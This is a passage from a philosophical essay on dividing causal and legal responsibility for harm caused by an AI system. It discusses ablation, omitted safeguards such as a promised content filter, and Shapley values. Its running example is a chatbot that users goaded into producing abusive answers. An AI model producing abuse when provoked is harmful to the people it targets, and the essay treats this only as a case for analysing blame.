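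These causes can be measured. An analyst with access to another version of the model can run the same prompts through it, and can test a missing safeguard by adding it. But someone has to decide which alternatives to include in the comparison. Countless absent safeguards could have prevented almost any harm, including some that nobody has invented. We normally count an omission as a cause only if someone should have acted, and Bernstein notes that some theories of causation include such expectations. A content filter that the operator had promised to install should therefore be included, even though no ablation of the system prompt would reveal its absence.

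### Found or set

The central dispute is whether people discover causal shares by measuring them or set them by a norm, which may itself use measurement. Kaiserman comes closest to the first view. He says that once the relevant context is fixed, finding each wrongdoer's contribution is "a purely causal inquiry", but that fixing the context for legal purposes may involve legal policy. So even on his account, a norm may affect the shares before anyone measures them.

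Even once the candidates, the baseline and every rate are settled, the share depends on the method. In the example with two posts, Braham and van Hees give the line 60% and the Shapley value gives it 67%. More runs of the model couldn't show which number to use, because both follow correctly from the same harm function. To choose between them, people have to say what they want the shares for and which conditions they accept.

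Measurement still limits which norms are reasonable. Someone who wrote a component that makes no difference in any combination shouldn't owe a share of the damages. In the running example, only the interaction of 6 is in dispute.

Blame needn't follow any of these divisions. Payments to a victim have to add up to the loss, but Braham and van Hees point out that someone with only a partial share of the cause may still bear full responsibility. If the operator knew the line went wrong in hostile threads, and the users knew they could goad the bot into abuse, both may be fully to blame for the same 12 answers.
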